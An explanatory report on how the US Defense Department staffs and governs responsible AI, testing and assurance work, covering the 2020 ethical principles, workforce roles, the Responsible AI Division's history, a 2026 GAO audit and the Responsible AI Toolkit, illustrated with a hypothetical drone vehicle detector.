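# Responsible AI, test and evaluation, and assurance roles in defense organizations

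## The jobs and the rules they carry out

The US Department of Defense (DoD), which has also used the name Department of War since September 2025, uses AI for tasks as different as predicting equipment repairs and recognizing targets. The department had 378 reported uses of AI as of February 2026, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, published that October by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. Some DoD employees check whether the law allows each use, whether the software works well enough to rely on, and whether people can shut it off if it goes wrong. Responsible AI staff write policy, review risks and advise projects. Testers run a system under set conditions and measure what it does. Assurance staff assemble test results and other evidence into a documented case, which an official approves or rejects.

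People in these roles check systems such as Maven, which DoD began in 2017. Maven detects and identifies objects in imagery and video and directs analysts to unusual activity in near real time. A simpler, hypothetical example is an AI that only finds vehicles in drone video and draws a box around each one, so that an analyst knows where to look.

### The five principles

Staff in all three jobs work from five principles that Secretary of Defense Mark Esper adopted in February 2020. The principles began as a proposal from the Defense Innovation Board, a committee of outside advisers that makes recommendations to DoD's leaders but does not speak for the department. Over 15 months, the board consulted more than 100 experts, held public sessions at two universities, collected almost 200 pages of public comments, and tested its draft against realistic scenarios in a classified session. The board's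 *AI Principles* sets out the proposed principles and 12 recommendations for putting them into practice, including better testing methods for AI and a scheme for sorting uses by risk.

The final wording of the principles appears in *A Closer Look*, from the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC), then DoD's central AI office. The principles cover both combat and non-combat uses.

| Principle | What DoD commits to | What that could mean for the vehicle detector |
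|---|---|---|
| Responsible | Personnel exercise appropriate judgment and care, and remain responsible for developing, deploying and using AI | An analyst or commander answers for acting on a false alert |
| Equitable | The department takes deliberate steps to minimize unintended bias | Testers check whether the detector confuses civilian trucks with military ones more often in some regions than in others |
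| Traceable | Relevant personnel understand the technology, and can audit its methods, data sources and documentation | The developer records where the training video came from and who labeled it |
| Reliable | Each system has explicit, well-defined uses, and DoD tests its safety, security and effectiveness within them for as long as it is in service | Good results over desert do not clear the detector for use over a city |
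| Governable | People can detect and avoid unintended consequences, and can disengage or deactivate a system that shows unintended behavior | The crew can switch the detector off in mid-mission and go back to watching the video unaided |

DoD changed the board's draft before adopting it. The draft said human beings should remain responsible for the development, deployment, use and "outcomes" of AI systems, but the adopted text omits outcomes. The draft also called for avoiding bias that would inadvertently harm people, while DoD promised to minimize unintended bias of any kind. Omitting outcomes is probably the more important change, because it narrows what people are responsible for.

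Words like "appropriate" leave much to the judgment of whoever applies them, and DoD's leaders knew this. Nextgov's *DOD releases first AI ethics principles* reported that officials at the launch promised not to field anything that failed the principles but conceded that guidance on applying them was still to come. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who then led the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, spoke of putting "non-obligatory language in contracts" and did not suggest enforcement at the start. Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks reaffirmed the principles in May 2021 and named the effort to apply them Responsible AI. A 2022 plan divided that effort into 64 pieces of work, which people then had to carry out project by project.

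### A day's work in each job

A responsible AI specialist might get a request from a unit that uses the vehicle detector over open country and wants to use it over a town. The specialist reads the developer's records and finds that nearly all the training video shows desert roads. The specialist then asks the project's engineers and lawyers what happens if the detector marks a school bus as a military truck, who sees the alert first, and how much time that person has to respond. The resulting risk assessment ranks the dangers and proposes remedies, such as collecting town footage first or requiring a second analyst to confirm each alert. The official task list for this kind of post, DoD's *AI Risk & Ethics Specialist*, includes all of this, along with measuring whether AI tools comply with the five principles and finding ways for users and developers to report concerns. The listed tasks are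 mostly to assess, communicate and coordinate, and none is to approve or stop a system.

Suppose a tester runs the detector on 5,000 short clips that are new to it, 1,000 with a vehicle and 4,000 without. The detector flags 900 of the clips with a vehicle, a sensitivity of 90 percent, and raises no alert on 3,800 of those without, a specificity of 95 percent. Even with these good figures, most alerts could be false on a real mission, where vehicles may be rare. If only one clip in a hundred contains a vehicle, 10,000 clips produce 90 correct alerts and 495 false ones. Roughly five alerts in six would then be false, and after a few hours many analysts would stop checking the alerts.

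Averages can also hide a weak spot. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 vehicles stand under trees and the detector finds 20 of them. That is 40 percent, but with so few examples the true rate could plausibly be between about 28 and 54 percent. The tester therefore asks for more footage of wooded ground before drawing a conclusion. DoD's *AI Test & Evaluation Specialist* lists such statistical testing among the job's core tasks, along with writing test plans, managing test data, studying how users interact with the system, and testing it against deliberate attempts to fool it. For a vehicle detector, such an attempt could be as simple as using netting or paint.

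Assurance staff start from the decision an official has to make about whether to use the detector, which the official must be able to justify later. They write a claim narrow enough for the evidence to support: the detector is good enough to direct an analyst's attention to vehicles on open ground in daylight, provided that the analyst checks every alert. They support the claim with test results, the security review, and records of the training data and of the training analysts received. They also record gaps in the evidence. Nobody has shown that the detector works under trees, so they either ask the tester for more data or propose a written limit on use. A good assurance case also has to serve several readers, including a procurement official who wants to know whether the contractor delivered what it promised and a commander who wants to know what the detector will miss in that night's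 operation.

In practice, one person may do two of these jobs. DoD's task list for testers includes building assurance cases, and the list for risk specialists includes continuously measuring "risk and assurance efforts".

### Developmental and operational testing

Testers are either developmental or operational, a division that goes back to aircraft testing. *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), a National Academies study of the Department of the Air Force, describes how the division works. Developmental testers work while engineers are still designing and building a system. They look for faults and check whether the system meets its technical specifications and the terms of the contract. Operational testers come in later and check whether typical military users can carry out their mission with the system in conditions as close as possible to combat. A system that fails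 developmental testing goes back to the engineers, and one that fails operational testing goes back to developmental testing. A system that passes both can enter service.

Running the vehicle detector on the 5,000 clips is developmental testing. An operational test would give the software to an ordinary drone crew working a night shift with a poor data link, against an opponent who hides trucks. It would measure whether the crew finds more trucks, or finds them sooner, than a crew without the software. The detector could pass the developmental test and fail the operational one for reasons that have little to do with its accuracy, for example because its boxes clutter the screen. Each military service has an operational test agency that runs such trials, and the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, an office that Congress created in 1983, oversees them.

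The National Academies committee concluded that the clean division between the two stages had served the Air Force well for about 70 years but fails for AI. An aircraft changes slowly after it enters service, whereas an AI model will certainly meet conditions absent from its training data. Engineers then retrain the model, which in effect produces a new product that needs testing again. The committee wanted testing to continue throughout a system's life, with equipment on board to record cases where the model went wrong. It also found that the Air Force had no standard, repeatable process for testing AI in its major programs. The service's few examples, including Maven, were capabilities it had added to existing systems after fielding, outside the usual acquisition process. One speaker told the committee, "We are not classically trained to do this [type of] T&E."

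### Official titles and the people who hold them

DoD describes this work in its Cyber Workforce Framework, a catalog of work roles that covers data and AI as well as cyber. DoW CIO's *Cyber Workforce Framework* lists 74 roles in seven groups and gives each role a definition and a list of tasks, knowledge and skills. A role describes work that a post involves, so the person who holds the post may have a different job title. *DOD 8140 Deep Dive* (Isnor, 2026), a briefing by an official in the chief information officer's workforce directorate, gives the list of roles as of January 28, 2026. The list includes the AI Test & Evaluation Specialist (code 672) and the AI Risk & Ethics Specialist (code 733), but no separate role for AI assurance.

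Many of the people in such posts are civilians, and many of the jobs have little to do with weapons. In 2026 the War Media Agency, a DoD media organization at Fort Meade, Maryland, advertised for a risk and ethics specialist under code 733 at GS-12, a middle grade on the federal pay scale. Applicants needed a degree in mathematics, statistics or actuarial science, or an equivalent mix of courses and experience, plus a year of specialized work at the grade below or its equivalent elsewhere. They had to be US citizens and able to get a secret clearance, and the person hired had six months to obtain the certification for the role. The duties included assessing data-poisoning threats, in which someone corrupts the data a model learns from, and sitting on Responsible AI working groups.

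Officers and enlisted personnel do AI work too. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), an earlier audit of the workforce, describes an Army command that brings in specialists directly as officers and Air Force codes that identify enlisted personnel with AI experience. The services offer civilians scholarships in exchange for service, and the Air Force repays up to $30,000 of their student loans for a three-year commitment. Contractors fill other posts. DoD's annual count of qualified cyber staff still excludes contractors, according to Isnor, and data and AI posts are due to be included only from the round that starts in October 2027. DoD froze civilian hiring in February 2025 but exempted every post in the framework that September.

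When GAO looked into it in 2023, DoD could not say how many people do this work. The department normally writes a standard definition of a workforce and then marks each post in its personnel records. It had done neither for AI, although it had added five AI roles to the framework in September 2022. In DoD's own 2021 interviews, 11 of 16 organizations cited the missing definition as a reason they had not begun to plan for AI staff. DoD later told GAO that it would code the roles by September 2026 and finish the remaining steps by March 2027, but all three of GAO's recommendations remained open as of September 2025. The office that oversees responsible AI had filled three of its ten authorized positions by February 2026, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026).

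### Statutes, directives and guidance

Two specialists with the same skills can have very different authority, depending on the source of the rule they carry out. A statute is an act of Congress, and DoD cannot waive it unless the act allows that. A statute can also formally define a profession, as a 1990 law did for the acquisition workforce, the people who buy DoD's equipment. That law directed DoD to identify the posts that belong to the workforce. However, agencies do not always carry out statutes promptly. A 2020 law required the government's personnel office to create an occupational category for AI or update an existing one, but GAO found that the office had done neither by April 2023.

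DoD also writes its own rules, which rank below statutes. The Secretary or Deputy Secretary sets policy in directives, and senior officials under them do so in instructions. Manuals supply procedures. DoW (2026) reissued the instruction that governs how officials draft, approve and publish all of these. These rules bind people inside the department, but its leaders can rewrite or waive them. For instance, the manual on cyber qualifications lets the heads of components (the services, agencies and other major parts of DoD) grant waivers if they record a justification and a plan to fix the problem.

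Voluntary guidance, such as a checklist or a recommended method, binds nobody unless a contract or an order makes it compulsory.

The 2020 principles are among the rules that DoD can change without a vote in Congress, since they rest on a memorandum from the Secretary. The Fort Meade vacancy still listed experience in applying them among the qualifications. But in January 2026, a later Secretary's memorandum set out a new AI strategy that gave Responsible AI a further meaning: the use of models free from usage policies that might limit lawful military applications.

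If a statute requires a test of the vehicle detector, a project manager who skips it is breaking the law. If an instruction requires the test, the manager can ask the responsible official for a waiver and may well get one. If the test comes from a voluntary checklist, the specialist who recommended it can only try to persuade the manager to run it.

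## The Responsible AI Division of the Pentagon's AI office

The Responsible AI Division depends mostly on persuasion. It is a small team in the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which leads DoD's AI policy and adoption, and it produces guidance, tools and training for the rest of the department. Since 2018, DoD has reorganized the division's parent office once and changed whom that office reports to twice.

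### From the JAIC to the Pathway

The division's work began in the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC). DoD opened the center in June 2018 under its chief information officer and told it to coordinate AI projects worth more than $15 million a year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD’s Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025). Its early missions included disaster relief, troop health and predicting equipment repairs.

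In May 2021, fifteen months after DoD adopted its ethical principles, the center became the coordinator for applying them. The Department of Defense (2021) announced this in a memo from Deputy Secretary Hicks, *Implementing Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the Department of Defense*. Hicks listed six "foundational tenets":

- **Governance:** set up oversight and accountability in each component and for the department as a whole.
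- **Warfighter trust:** train the people who use AI, and build a testing framework that includes real-time monitoring, measures of an algorithm's confidence, and feedback from users.
- **Product and acquisition lifecycle:** develop tools, policies and guidance for managing risk throughout the life of an AI product.
- **Requirements validation:** write responsible AI into the formal requirements for new systems.
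- **Ecosystem:** work with allies, universities, companies and other agencies, and promote shared norms.
- **Workforce:** recruit, train and keep people who can do the work.

The ethical principles describe an acceptable system, and the tenets describe what the department has to do to get one. Requirements, for example, state what a new system must be able to do, so they shape both what the contractor builds and what the testers check. If the vehicle detector's requirements mention only desert roads, nobody has to prove that it works in a town. Once the requirements include towns, the developer has to make the detector work there, and the responsible AI specialist no longer relies on a project manager's goodwill.

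Hicks also created a Responsible AI Working Council, through which the center would coordinate everyone else. Its members were colonels, Navy captains or civilians of equal rank. They came from the military departments, the Joint Staff, Special Operations Command and 13 central offices, including the general counsel, the inspector general and the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation. The council had 150 days, until late October 2021, to finish a plan with specific actions, timelines and, where applicable, metrics. Hicks called the council an "initial" body and left its later role to be set in the plan.

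The plan came out in June 2022, about eight months late, probably in part because of a reorganization. In December 2021 Hicks had ordered DoD to merge the JAIC with three other organizations to form the CDAO. The DoD Inspector General (2024) lists the three as the Office of Advancing Analytics, the Chief Data Officer and Defense Digital Services. The CDAO's head reported directly to the deputy secretary, who traditionally runs the department day to day. Hicks later said the change was meant to produce an "empowered" AI chief.

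The plan, titled the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Strategy and Implementation Pathway* and usually called "the Pathway", groups 64 lines of effort under the six tenets and assigns them to particular organizations. Officials told GAO that one of the first lines of effort DoD completed was having components appoint or hire responsible AI leads. Others covered an inventory of the department's AI, changes to purchasing, and ways to measure performance.

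Under the Pathway, the CDAO supplies guidance and policy, and the components carry out the work and have to find the people and resources for it themselves. DoD's 2023 data and AI strategy left them further room by directing each component to proceed according to its own assessment of its maturity.

Suppose the Marine Corps buys the vehicle detector. The division can publish a method for checking whether the software confuses civilian trucks with military ones, and it can train the Marine Corps' responsible AI lead to use it. The Marine Corps decides whether to run the check, who runs it and how much to spend on it. If the Marine Corps does nothing, the division can bring the matter to the Working Council or report it up its own chain of command. Hicks's memo gave the JAIC's director the job of assessing and reporting on progress, but no power to stop a project.

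### What the staff did

Diane Staheli became chief of Responsible AI shortly before the Pathway appeared and saw it through to publication. She came from MIT Lincoln Laboratory, where she had led research groups, and had trained in software engineering and human factors, the study of how people interact with technology. In *RAI Chief Diane Staheli*, an interview the CDAO published in December 2022, she said the office's role in the Pathway was to "synchronize and coordinate".

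Staheli's team concentrated on tools and guidance. The staff planned to identify what developers, program managers and senior leaders each needed, then separate tools specific to responsible AI, such as software that reduces bias or helps explain a model's output, from general good practice in building machine learning systems. They would run pilot programs to find out whether promising tools were useful. Staheli expected a first working set within a year, and the department later put much of this material into its Responsible AI Toolkit.

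The team was also developing a curriculum for the whole department, both for people who needed only an introduction and for those who might want to make a career of the subject. Because the field was new, the staff were starting a consortium of universities to encourage research and develop future specialists. They also worked with other CDAO staff on the AI inventory and on purchasing. Much of the job therefore involved getting other people to act, and it would have suited someone comfortable with both engineers and committees.

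Officials described the division's task to GAO slightly differently, as speeding up AI adoption by building trust through rigorous assessment, testing and monitoring, while streamlining policy and regulatory barriers. The reasoning, which goes back to the Pathway, is that people hesitate to use software they do not trust, so good evidence that it works gets it into service sooner.

This is persuasive as long as the evidence is favorable. If an assessment finds that the vehicle detector fails over towns, the correct response is to delay it or restrict its use. A team whose leaders judge it by the speed of adoption could then face pressure to test less thoroughly or to describe the failure as a minor limitation.

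The team's place in the office also changed. In 2022 Staheli worked in the AI Assurance Directorate, close to the people who did testing. A February 2025 organization chart (CDAO, 2025) appears to put Responsible AI under the deputy for policy, and assurance under a different deputy who also handled acquisition. If so, the people who wrote the guidance and the people who checked models had different bosses. That arrangement makes some sense for a team that drafts policy, but it puts more distance between the people who write a test method and those who find out whether it works.

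Two other parts of the CDAO now share the work. The Policy Branch takes part in "sandboxes", interagency exercises that compare specific uses of AI with existing DoD policy to find gaps, risks and problems with safety or performance. The Capabilities and Development Branch plans to collect lessons from responsible AI tools and distribute them across the department. Budget plans for fiscal 2025 and 2026 called for the program to develop new tools for testing safety and performance and to transfer some of its main capabilities to other CDAO directorates and DoD partners, according to HigherGov's *Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer (CDAO) Activities*, a summary of budget documents.

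### Departures and a new boss

At the start of his second term in 2025, President Trump told agencies to cut their workforces drastically and review their contracts. The CDAO then lost senior leaders and technical employees in what DefenseScoop's *Pentagon’s AI office eliminates CTO directorate in pursuit of ‘efficiencies’* called an "exodus." The office also abolished the post of chief technology officer (CTO) and the directorate under it, which had received more than $340 million in fiscal 2024. Bill Streilein, the first CTO, had returned to Lincoln Laboratory.

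A CDAO official told DefenseScoop that the cut would have "minimal mission impact" because the other directorates each had their own technical staff. The official would not say where the CTO's employees, duties and money had gone. The February chart lists the CTO separately from Responsible AI, so the cut did not abolish the division. It may still have made the division's work harder, since a small team that recommends technical tools needs colleagues to build and test them.

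On August 14, 2025, Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg gave up direct supervision of the CDAO and placed it under Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, effective immediately. Feinberg also gave Michael 60 days to write a new AI strategy and three months to recommend changes to the charter that sets out the CDAO's powers. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon moves AI office under R&D, raising fears it’s ‘demoting AI’* explained that the old arrangement had been unusual because the CDAO had authority over policy, research and procurement, which DoD normally splits among three under secretaries.

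Retired Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, the JAIC's first director, thought the armed forces would take the move as a sign that AI "isn't a priority", whatever Feinberg intended. He said the move would have made more sense if the department had been much further along in adopting AI. He also pointed out that Feinberg's memo left open what would happen to the CDAO's links with the combatant commands, which had tried out and deployed the office's technology.

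Radha Iyengar Plumb, a former head of the CDAO, and Michael Horowitz, a former DoD policy official, made a fuller case in *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?* (2025), published on the website of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank that takes no position of its own. They argued that placing AI under research would suggest to the military that the technology was not ready. They added that the CDAO's policies and software would have to go through the ordinary administrative and budget process, which they believed had held AI back before. As evidence of what the old arrangement could do, they cited a CDAO-led program to modernize military operations centers' information systems, which produced a first usable version in 18 months and deployed worldwide six months later.

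That example shows that the CDAO could move quickly when it reported to the deputy secretary, but not how the same program would have done under Michael. The Congressional Research Service, which called the move "an effective demotion", offered a closer comparison with the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the military. The unit had once reported to the same under secretary, and senior officials reportedly said that this had "impeded its influence". Congress then required the unit's director to report directly to the Secretary. The research service noted that Congress could consider the same arrangement for the CDAO.

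A defense official told Breaking Defense that the move would add no layers of review and would join research and deployment in a single "innovation engine". One former official saw a possible advantage in the move if it meant AI was becoming a normal part of the department's business, but worried about delay.

Andrew Mapes, the CDAO's acting principal deputy, defended the result nine months later in Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026). He said the office no longer had to maintain its own business office and could concentrate on delivering software. He acknowledged the fear that DoD had demoted AI, but said, "if anything, I think it's made it more prominent." His view had some support, since Michael had kept AI on DoD's list of critical technology areas while cutting the list from 14 to six, and the CDAO had launched GenAI.mil, a platform that gives DoD personnel access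 to commercial AI models.

Mapes was defending the organization he helped run. A later missed deadline weakens the claim that the move had made the office faster, though it does not prove that the move slowed it down. GenAI.mil was one of seven priority projects that the January 2026 AI strategy gave to the CDAO. According to *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026), DoD missed its own July deadline for the first demonstrations of these projects and made no statement about their status.

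Both sides were arguing about how quickly DoD would adopt AI. Plumb and Horowitz mentioned safeguards mainly to reject the idea that responsible use and rapid adoption conflict. For the Responsible AI Division, the change probably matters most for its leverage over other organizations. Before the change, if a military service ignored the Pathway, the CDAO could raise it with the deputy secretary, who outranked everyone involved. The CDAO now reports to one of several under secretaries, and the staff of the others sit on the Working Council that the division is supposed to coordinate. Michael can ask them to cooperate but cannot give them orders. It is unclear how often the division appealed to the deputy secretary, so the practical loss may be small.

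### What GAO found in 2026

GAO began examining the program in September 2024, after a Senate report on that year's defense bill called for a review, and published its results in October 2026. The auditors surveyed ten components: the Army, Navy, Air Force, Space Force and Marine Corps, the Defense Intelligence Agency, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, Special Operations Command and Cyber Command. Each answered questions about one use of AI, such as automatic target recognition or agentic AI (software that carries out tasks with some independence).

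Ten cases cannot represent the whole department, and GAO warned against generalizing from them. CDAO officials thought that DoD probably had more uses of AI than the 378 in its count. The survey ran from June 12 to August 14, 2025, the day Feinberg moved the CDAO, so the answers describe the program only as it was before the move.

The components had made reasonable progress on formal governance. Nine of the ten had established oversight bodies in their guidance or taken steps to do so, and seven had at least begun to set up oversight activities. An oversight body might be a board that meets to discuss AI, and an oversight activity might be that board's review of a project before it goes into use.

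The projects themselves were weaker:

- Four respondents said that none of the requirements for their system matched the Responsible AI tenets.
- Four said that their offices had not identified operational risks.
- Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's output after deployment. The other seven said that someone would.

The missing requirements are probably the most serious of these, because a contractor has no duty to deliver what the requirements omit, and a tester has no agreed standard for it. The answers about monitoring are harder to interpret, because someone else in the organization may have had a plan that the respondent had never seen. Even so, the people who answer questions about a system should know whether there is a plan to monitor it for failures.

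Two components described obstacles that would stop even a conscientious project team. A Marine Corps respondent said that responsible AI tools were not available in the classified environment. A team developing a targeting system on a classified network may therefore have to work without the division's software. An Air Force respondent said that companies disclosed too little about the data, algorithms or other characteristics of their proprietary models. The traceability principle depends on this information, but a project manager cannot get it from a company that has no obligation to disclose it.

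GAO also found that the Working Council did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. CDAO officials said that other work had taken priority, including a toolkit for generative AI and a government-wide effort on managing AI risks. Officials from four components told GAO that they had run into problems during those months and that collaboration could have helped. The Joint Staff had trouble coordinating its tasks under the Pathway. The Air Force was building its own governance system and struggled to find out what other components were doing.

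The council stopped meeting before Trump took office and started again in the month that the CDAO changed bosses, so the upheaval of 2025 does not explain the lapse. The officials' explanation suggests that they were short of time. The projects that displaced the council were also about managing AI risk, so a small staff seems to have set aside one part of its job to do another.

Staheli said in 2022 that the Pathway's adoption formalized the program's governance, but four years later the council still had no charter setting out its members' responsibilities or how often they should meet. GAO concluded that the council was at risk of lapsing again. A charter would make regular meetings a formal requirement, though it would not give the council power over the components.

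Progress on the Pathway was also slow. CDAO records showed 29 of the 64 lines of effort still incomplete in April 2026. Bureaucracy Times' *Pentagon Pushes Battlefield AI While Oversight Plan Falls Behind Its Own Targets* (2026) compared this figure with DoD's own targets of 56 percent complete by fiscal 2024, 76 percent by fiscal 2025 and 84 percent by fiscal 2026. The 35 finished lines were just under 55 percent of the total, one line short of what DoD had planned to finish by September 2024. To reach the fiscal 2026 target, it needed to complete 19 more in about five months.

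Counts like this give all 64 lines equal weight, although appointing a responsible AI lead is much easier than changing how the department writes requirements. They are also weak evidence of whether the finished work did any good. Besides completed tasks, Staheli had wanted to track whether the team's work was "having an impact". Bureaucracy Times reported GAO's finding that the CDAO still had no metrics for the implementation of Responsible AI itself. DoD could therefore count what it had finished without knowing whether its AI systems had become more reliable or easier to control.

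The staff shortage helps explain much of this. A 2023 memo authorized ten posts for the division, including an AI ethicist and specialists in systems engineering and program management. In February 2026, when only three were filled, CDAO officials told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the others or add staff while the office restructured after its move. The 2025 hiring freeze cannot fully explain the vacancies, because by February 2026 DoD had exempted posts such as the AI risk and ethics specialist's.

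This is also the clearest harm the evidence links to the August 2025 move. Officials gave the restructuring as a reason for leaving the seven posts empty, whereas the delays and the lapse of the council began before it.

GAO recommended that the CDAO give the Working Council a charter and address the division's workforce needs. DoD agreed to both recommendations by email. GAO cannot enforce them, and it listed both as open without a completion date. GAO also suggested that Congress consider ordering DoD to carry out earlier recommendations on AI collaboration and the AI workforce. In 2023, DoD had partially agreed to set a timeline for defining its AI workforce, but it later said it needed more money to finish the work. Given that history, DoD's agreement is weak evidence that it will soon fill the seven posts.

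### More work for fewer people

The division's responsibilities were growing in the meantime. In June 2026 President Trump signed a national security memorandum that made assurance one of its four pillars, meaning that AI should be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and follow applicable laws and policies. The memorandum did not assign this work to any particular office or direct money toward it, according to Jordan Kane, a fellow at the Horizon Institute for Public Service, and Hamza Chaudhry, who works on national security at the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI.

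Kane and Chaudhry reported in August that the Responsible AI office had taken on assurance in practice because nobody else had. Its staff began to build clearer processes for test and evaluation in the spring of 2026, but the office then lost people to a federal program that paid employees to resign and to a return-to-office order. Kane and Chaudhry did not say how many left, and these losses may be additional to the seven vacancies that GAO counted in February or may partly overlap with them. With three people left, one more resignation would cut the staff by a third.

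Kane and Chaudhry want the Secretary to create another priority project to address DoD's shortages of skilled people, computing power, data, and the means to evaluate AI. A single leader from the Responsible AI office would run it with a budget, and the department would judge it by results such as engineers hired and cleared. If the project had not moved money toward its goals within two years, the Secretary would ask Congress for dedicated funds.

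The plan would use the chain of command that critics of the 2025 move disliked. Michael, the under secretary who now oversees the CDAO, personally reviews the metrics of priority projects every month, so this project's leader would regularly have his attention. Kane and Chaudhry concede that the plan would also give a large new job to an already depleted office. They are counting on the project's status to attract the staff that the division has not been able to hire.

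## The Responsible AI Toolkit and what it asks of a project

The division's main product is the Responsible AI Toolkit, a public website where a project team answers questions about its AI system, records the risks it finds, and looks up software and methods for reducing them. The CDAO released it on November 14, 2023. Nextgov's *Pentagon releases responsible AI toolkit* (2023) reports that the office had shared it within the department and with international partners a couple of months earlier. The release notice, the CDAO's *Responsible AI Toolkit* (2023), called the process voluntary.

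### The worksheets behind it

Part of the method came from the Defense Innovation Unit, which buys prototypes from commercial companies. The unit began working to apply the ethical principles to its AI projects in March 2020, a month after DoD adopted them. In November 2021 it published its Responsible AI Guidelines, which consist of worksheets for planning, development and deployment. Jared Dunnmon, the unit's technical director for AI, called the guidelines a "step-by-step framework" for companies, DoD partners and program managers (Vergun, *Defense Innovation Unit Publishes 'Responsible AI Guidelines'*).

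Eleven companies tried the worksheets in 2022. The Defense Innovation Unit's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence 2022 in Review* estimates that each worksheet takes 2 to 6 hours, so a full set would take 6 to 18 hours, and risky projects could need more. Several companies' first answers were too short for the staff to judge whether the project followed the guidelines. Others were unsure whether the guidelines were law and consulted their lawyers.

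One company hesitated to explain how it checked for bias because it feared giving away its algorithm. The unit resolved this by promising confidentiality and explaining that it wanted the company's performance measures, not its source code. The Air Force respondent who told GAO that companies disclose too little about their models had a similar problem, which a narrower question may sometimes be enough to solve.

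The CDAO combined the worksheets with other material, including a risk framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology and an engineering standard for ethical concerns, according to its *RAI Toolkit Executive Summary*. Its staff went through the five principles phrase by phrase and listed the kinds of tools each phrase called for. They then surveyed existing tools, which showed what DoD would still have to build. The first version listed more than 70 tools, most of them open-source. The CDAO does not endorse these tools, and a team still needs the usual approval before installing one.

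### How the assessment works

The core of the toolkit is the SHIELD assessment, named after six kinds of activity. The website spreads these activities, which overlap somewhat, across the seven stages of a project's life.

| Activity | What the team does | Main stages |
|---|---|---|
| Set Foundations | Identifies the relevant laws, people, uses and possible harms | Intake |
| Hone Operationalizations | Turns these into requirements, a list of risks, and ways to measure both | Ideation, assessment |
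| Improve & Innovate | Reduces the risks and looks for improvements beyond the minimum | Development or acquisition, use |
| Evaluate Progress | Tests the system and the people who will operate it | Testing, deployment |
| Log for Traceability | Keeps records, reports incidents and shares lessons | Deployment, use |
| Detect via Continuous Monitoring | Watches for declining performance and new risks | Use |

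The team tracks its risks from stage to stage as "statements of concern". Each is a sentence or two describing a possible problem or opportunity, with an estimate of its impact and likelihood. The team gives each statement a priority, proposes a remedy, and decides how to check whether the remedy works.

Every question has labels showing who should deal with it. In *The DoD’s Approach to Responsible AI & The Responsible AI Toolkit*, Brooks defines the roles: one person does the work, another is accountable for it and gives final approval, and others help, advise or receive updates. Participants can include commanders, program managers, lawyers, engineers, testers and AI ethics and risk specialists. A program manager can therefore pass a question about training data to a data scientist. In a very small team, one person may have to fill most of the roles.

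The CDAO marks the most important questions as "gates" and recommends that a team resolve them before moving to the next stage. The CDAO's *What is Responsible AI (RAI)?* leaves it to project teams to define some of the gates more precisely, for example by choosing a minimum score, so the people who want to pass a gate may also decide how hard it is to pass.

### A vehicle detector from intake to retirement

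Suppose a program office wants to buy the vehicle detector for drone crews. At **intake**, the program manager looks for lessons from similar projects, works out which laws and policies apply, and names a senior official who will be accountable for the legal, ethical and safety risks. The team then describes the detector's intended use, which is to direct an analyst's attention to vehicles and not to select targets. The last question for this stage in the CDAO's *Overview of RAI Activities Throughout the Product Life Cycle* is whether the team has the approvals it needs to proceed. Those approvals must come from the project's own chain of command.

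During **ideation**, the team turns the crews' needs into requirements. It translates "find trucks on roads by day" into a function, drawing a box around each vehicle, and then into a specification, such as a minimum detection rate at a given altitude. The CDAO also wants the team to consider what happens if people use the system for another purpose, and which of its actions need human approval. The risk specialist writes the first statements of concern.

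At the **assessment** stage, a data scientist examines the training data while a tester chooses measures of success and failure. Here are three real questions from the CDAO, with hypothetical answers:

| Question | Answer | Statement of concern | What the team does |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Is the data representative of the use case/deployment context?" | No. Nearly all the video shows desert roads, but crews also fly over towns. | The detector may miss vehicles in towns or mark sheds as vehicles. High impact, high likelihood. | The contractor collects town footage, and the tester measures errors there separately. |
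| Is it "better to minimize certain types of error"? | Yes. A missed vehicle is worse than a false alert, so the detector should raise more alerts. | Analysts may stop checking alerts because so many are false. Medium impact, high likelihood. | A trial with real crews measures how many correct alerts analysts dismiss late in a shift. |
| "Is there a process for system rollback and/or stoppage?" | Only in part. Crews can switch the detector off, but the contractor keeps no earlier version. | A faulty update could leave crews without a working detector. Medium impact, low likelihood. | The contract requires a stored copy of the last approved version, and staff check a sample of alerts after each update. |

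The team also has to decide whether AI suits the job. If a simple motion sensor would find the trucks just as well, the office can skip the remaining stages.

At the **development or acquisition** stage, the answers start to cost money. In the CDAO's *RAI Toolkit*, a later version of the questions, the office and its contractor have to settle who is responsible if the system fails, who may audit the model, and whether both have budgeted for monitoring, retraining and user training. An office that forgets to buy audit rights may have to negotiate for them after signing the contract, when it has less leverage. Robinson and Hanna (2023), in *RAI Toolkit*, describe a training exercise that sends participants to this stage to check their plans and budgets.

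The engineers can also look for a tool that addresses the first concern. The CDAO gives the example of a project that detects and tracks objects. It could add software that estimates how certain the model is, or that detects input unlike the model's training data. When a drone crosses from desert to town, the software could warn the analyst to rely less on the model's bounding boxes. This would help the project meet the governable principle.

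At the **testing** stage, the tester checks the camera, data and model separately and then together. The CDAO includes natural disturbances such as haze, deliberate attacks, changes in the data over time, and human error among the things to test for. If the detector finds 90 percent of vehicles on open ground but only 60 percent in towns, the statement of concern about towns stays open, and the manager can pay for more training data or restrict the detector to open country. The team also checks that it has the necessary security approvals.

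During **integration and deployment**, ordinary crews try the detector on the equipment they will use. The office trains them and then checks whether the training worked. The CDAO also expects the project to have a way to report failures and raise concerns, and asks the team to consider how whistleblowers will be protected. An analyst who notices that the detector keeps missing trucks in one district needs to know whom to tell, and that person needs time to investigate.

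Once the detector is in **use**, staff keep testing it, watch for crews using it in new ways, and retrain it when conditions change. The CDAO wants the team to decide in advance when to retire a system and to record near misses in a repository for other DoD projects. If crews begin flying over towns despite the restriction, staff should notice through monitoring, and whoever investigates can read the written concern to learn why the restriction exists.

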